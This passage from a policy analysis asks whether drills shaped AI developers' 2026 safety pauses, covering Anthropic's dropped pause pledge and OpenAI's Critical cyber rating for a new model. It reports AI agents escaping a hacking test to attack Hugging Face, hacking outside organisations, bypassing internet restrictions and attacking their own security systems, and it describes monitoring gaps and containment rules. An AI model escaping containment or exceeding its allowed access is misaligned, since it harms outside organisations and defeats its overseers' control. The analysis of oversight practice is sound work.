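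The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was less impressed. It wrote the next month that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that Anthropic received the institute's highest grade, a C+.

### Anthropic removes a condition it might have had to meet

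In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old rule depended only on Anthropic's own model and safeguards, but the new one also depends on how close its rivals are. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, where a competitor is two months behind, the old rule would require a pause and the new one might not. The policy is now weakest when rivals are close, which is the situation many AI scenarios warn about.

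There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops and its less careful rivals continue, the company with the worst safeguards may end up with the most capable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework also makes a narrower allowance for rivals. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce that it is lowering them and remain more protective than the rival.

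A scenario exercise could have led to Anthropic's revision. Executives who played through a close race might well conclude that they would never keep the pledge and should stop making it. That would count as uptake, even though many people would think the new policy was worse. Anthropic hasn't published any evidence of such an exercise, and competition is enough to explain the revision.

### OpenAI's imagined case and the real one

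OpenAI's 2023 framework included a short scenario about a future model reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI faced that situation in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, so its scenario can be compared unusually directly with its later decisions.

| | The 2023 scenario | Astra in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Staff forecast that a model still in training will be Critical within six months | On 7 August OpenAI decides that Astra may already be Critical |
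| Training | Stops until safeguards reduce the risk to High | Some work stops, and some continues under stricter controls |
| End of the case | Safeguards reduce the risk to High, and independent auditors confirm it | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating, judges its safeguards sufficient and releases the model on 3 September |

*Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating on 1 September. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later.

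The framework affected what OpenAI did. Once the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, such as access to other software. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first offered the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers. Without a threshold written in advance, executives would have had to argue about whether the test results mattered.

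It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its commitment. The 2025 framework called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards for the Critical level. Some Astra training continued in August in environments that met new security requirements. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether those requirements counted as the specified safeguards, in which case it followed its rule, or were a temporary measure, in which case it probably didn't.

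OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, 11 days after deciding that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, it still used the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI seems to have expected more warning than it got, as in its 2023 scenario, which gave the company six months.

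### Which came first, the incident or the pause?

Astra's test results were only one reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table lists the pauses alongside the events that preceded them.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or finding | What the developer paused |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then pauses some training for two weeks |
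| Summer | Anthropic's models hack outside organisations during tests | Anthropic slows development and resumes after adding safeguards |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra may be Critical | Many Astra tasks stay paused until they meet stricter security rules, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stays on hold until 28 August |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research agent gets past internet restrictions and contacts an outside chatbot | By 25 September, OpenAI pauses training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools |

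OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in OpenAI's research, and doesn't mention any earlier exercise. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down over safety concerns and resumed work after adding safeguards. The account of September comes from Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), published on a partisan site. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

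The order of events suggests that incidents, rather than exercises, were the main cause of the slowdowns. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February but slowed down anyway after its models hacked real organisations. OpenAI still had a rule about halting development, but it began its first pause because of the attack, several weeks before it decided that Astra might be Critical. A pause therefore did not require a written commitment. Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly resulted from a threshold.

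OpenAI had also foreseen part of the danger. It warned in its 2025 framework that a model with High cyber skills might get past the controls meant to contain it if it could also act alone for long periods. The company has treated some of its models as High since February 2026, five months before the attack. Yet it admitted in August that its monitoring, which concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous, had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the attack.

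Despite the warning in the framework, OpenAI had apparently not given its own tests equal protection. A drill might have led it to do so. The facilitator could have told staff that an agent in a hacking test had reached the internet, then asked who would see it and how long they would take to stop it. To answer, staff would have had to check which runs had monitoring. If OpenAI did hold a drill like this, not all the relevant teams had learned the lesson by July.

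After the attack, OpenAI quickly set specific rules. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. A rule this precise is easy to rehearse and time. OpenAI also based a test on the real attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

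Learning from the last incident also has limits, because the next one may be different. In August OpenAI described new controls to isolate risky work from the internet. If the account of 20 September is right, an agent got past internet restrictions about a month later. Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus. Similarly, a developer can close one route out of its systems, only for its next model to get out through another.

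### What would give earlier exercises credit?

OpenAI's drills may have helped staff respond faster, even if they didn't cause the decision to pause. The company's silence about them doesn't prove that they had no effect, because a company explaining itself after an attack will naturally write about the attack.

The best evidence would be a drill report from before July that recommended wider monitoring, followed by a budget request or a half-finished engineering project. That would show that the incident sped up a change already under way. A written procedure from before July for stopping risky research runs would be almost as good, particularly if staff used it on the first day. Investigators could also check whether teams that had taken part in a drill contained their agents sooner than similar teams that had not, which would be some evidence that the drill helped.

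The public details of OpenAI's response are weak evidence that it improvised. After the first stop, staff reviewed research tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A company that had rehearsed this emergency might have ranked the tasks by risk in advance. But an attack that showed the old security rules were inadequate would have been a good reason to check everything again, even if such a ranking existed.

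The most successful drills may be missing from the public record. If a drill led a developer to isolate its tests and an agent then failed to escape, the company would have no incident to disclose, and only its staff or auditors with access to its files would know that the drill had helped.

### Who asks for new thinking

More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

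If Coxon is right, these executives are in much the same position as Beta Co's managers, and another frightening scenario would add little. They would gain more from an exercise that tested possible agreements with rivals.

It is less clear who is responsible for following up on the exercises' recommendations. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 to run its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). By mid-August 2026 it had disbanded the Preparedness team, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the *Financial Times*. That team was supposed to manage the safety drills. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cautions that the timing doesn't prove a connection with the Hugging Face attack. Other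 teams can run drills, and OpenAI said in October that its exercises continue. But the team that knew the earlier drills' findings no longer exists as a unit, so unfinished recommendations are easier to lose.

### How much time a release leaves

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after deciding that it might be Critical. That would have been too little time even for an exercise as fast as Unum's. Short drills could still fit, since two hours is enough to test who has the authority to stop a run. Longer exercises have to take place before the model exists and use the capabilities that staff expect in six months or a year. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for this kind of forecasting because strong security takes time to build. The pauses in 2026 gave OpenAI some of that time at the last moment, but caused what it called "great cost and delays" to its research.

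### Whether a safer option can make money

OpenAI had very different alternatives in its two kinds of decision over Astra. For the release, it had a workable compromise, which was to sell the model widely while keeping the most advanced cyber features for selected testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, but the company could still earn money from the model. The compromise reduced the danger from customers more than the danger from the model itself, which OpenAI had to control even before the release.

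For training, the safer options cost more and earned nothing directly. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A long pause would cost far more if rivals kept going, which is why executives at several companies say they want a slowdown but would lose too much by starting one alone. As a compromise, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped the riskiest work for a few weeks and resumed it with better safeguards.

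These choices fit the company cases, in which ABC Co changed because it had an acceptable alternative. Developers could use exercises to work out compromises, such as a restricted release or a joint pause, before they need them.
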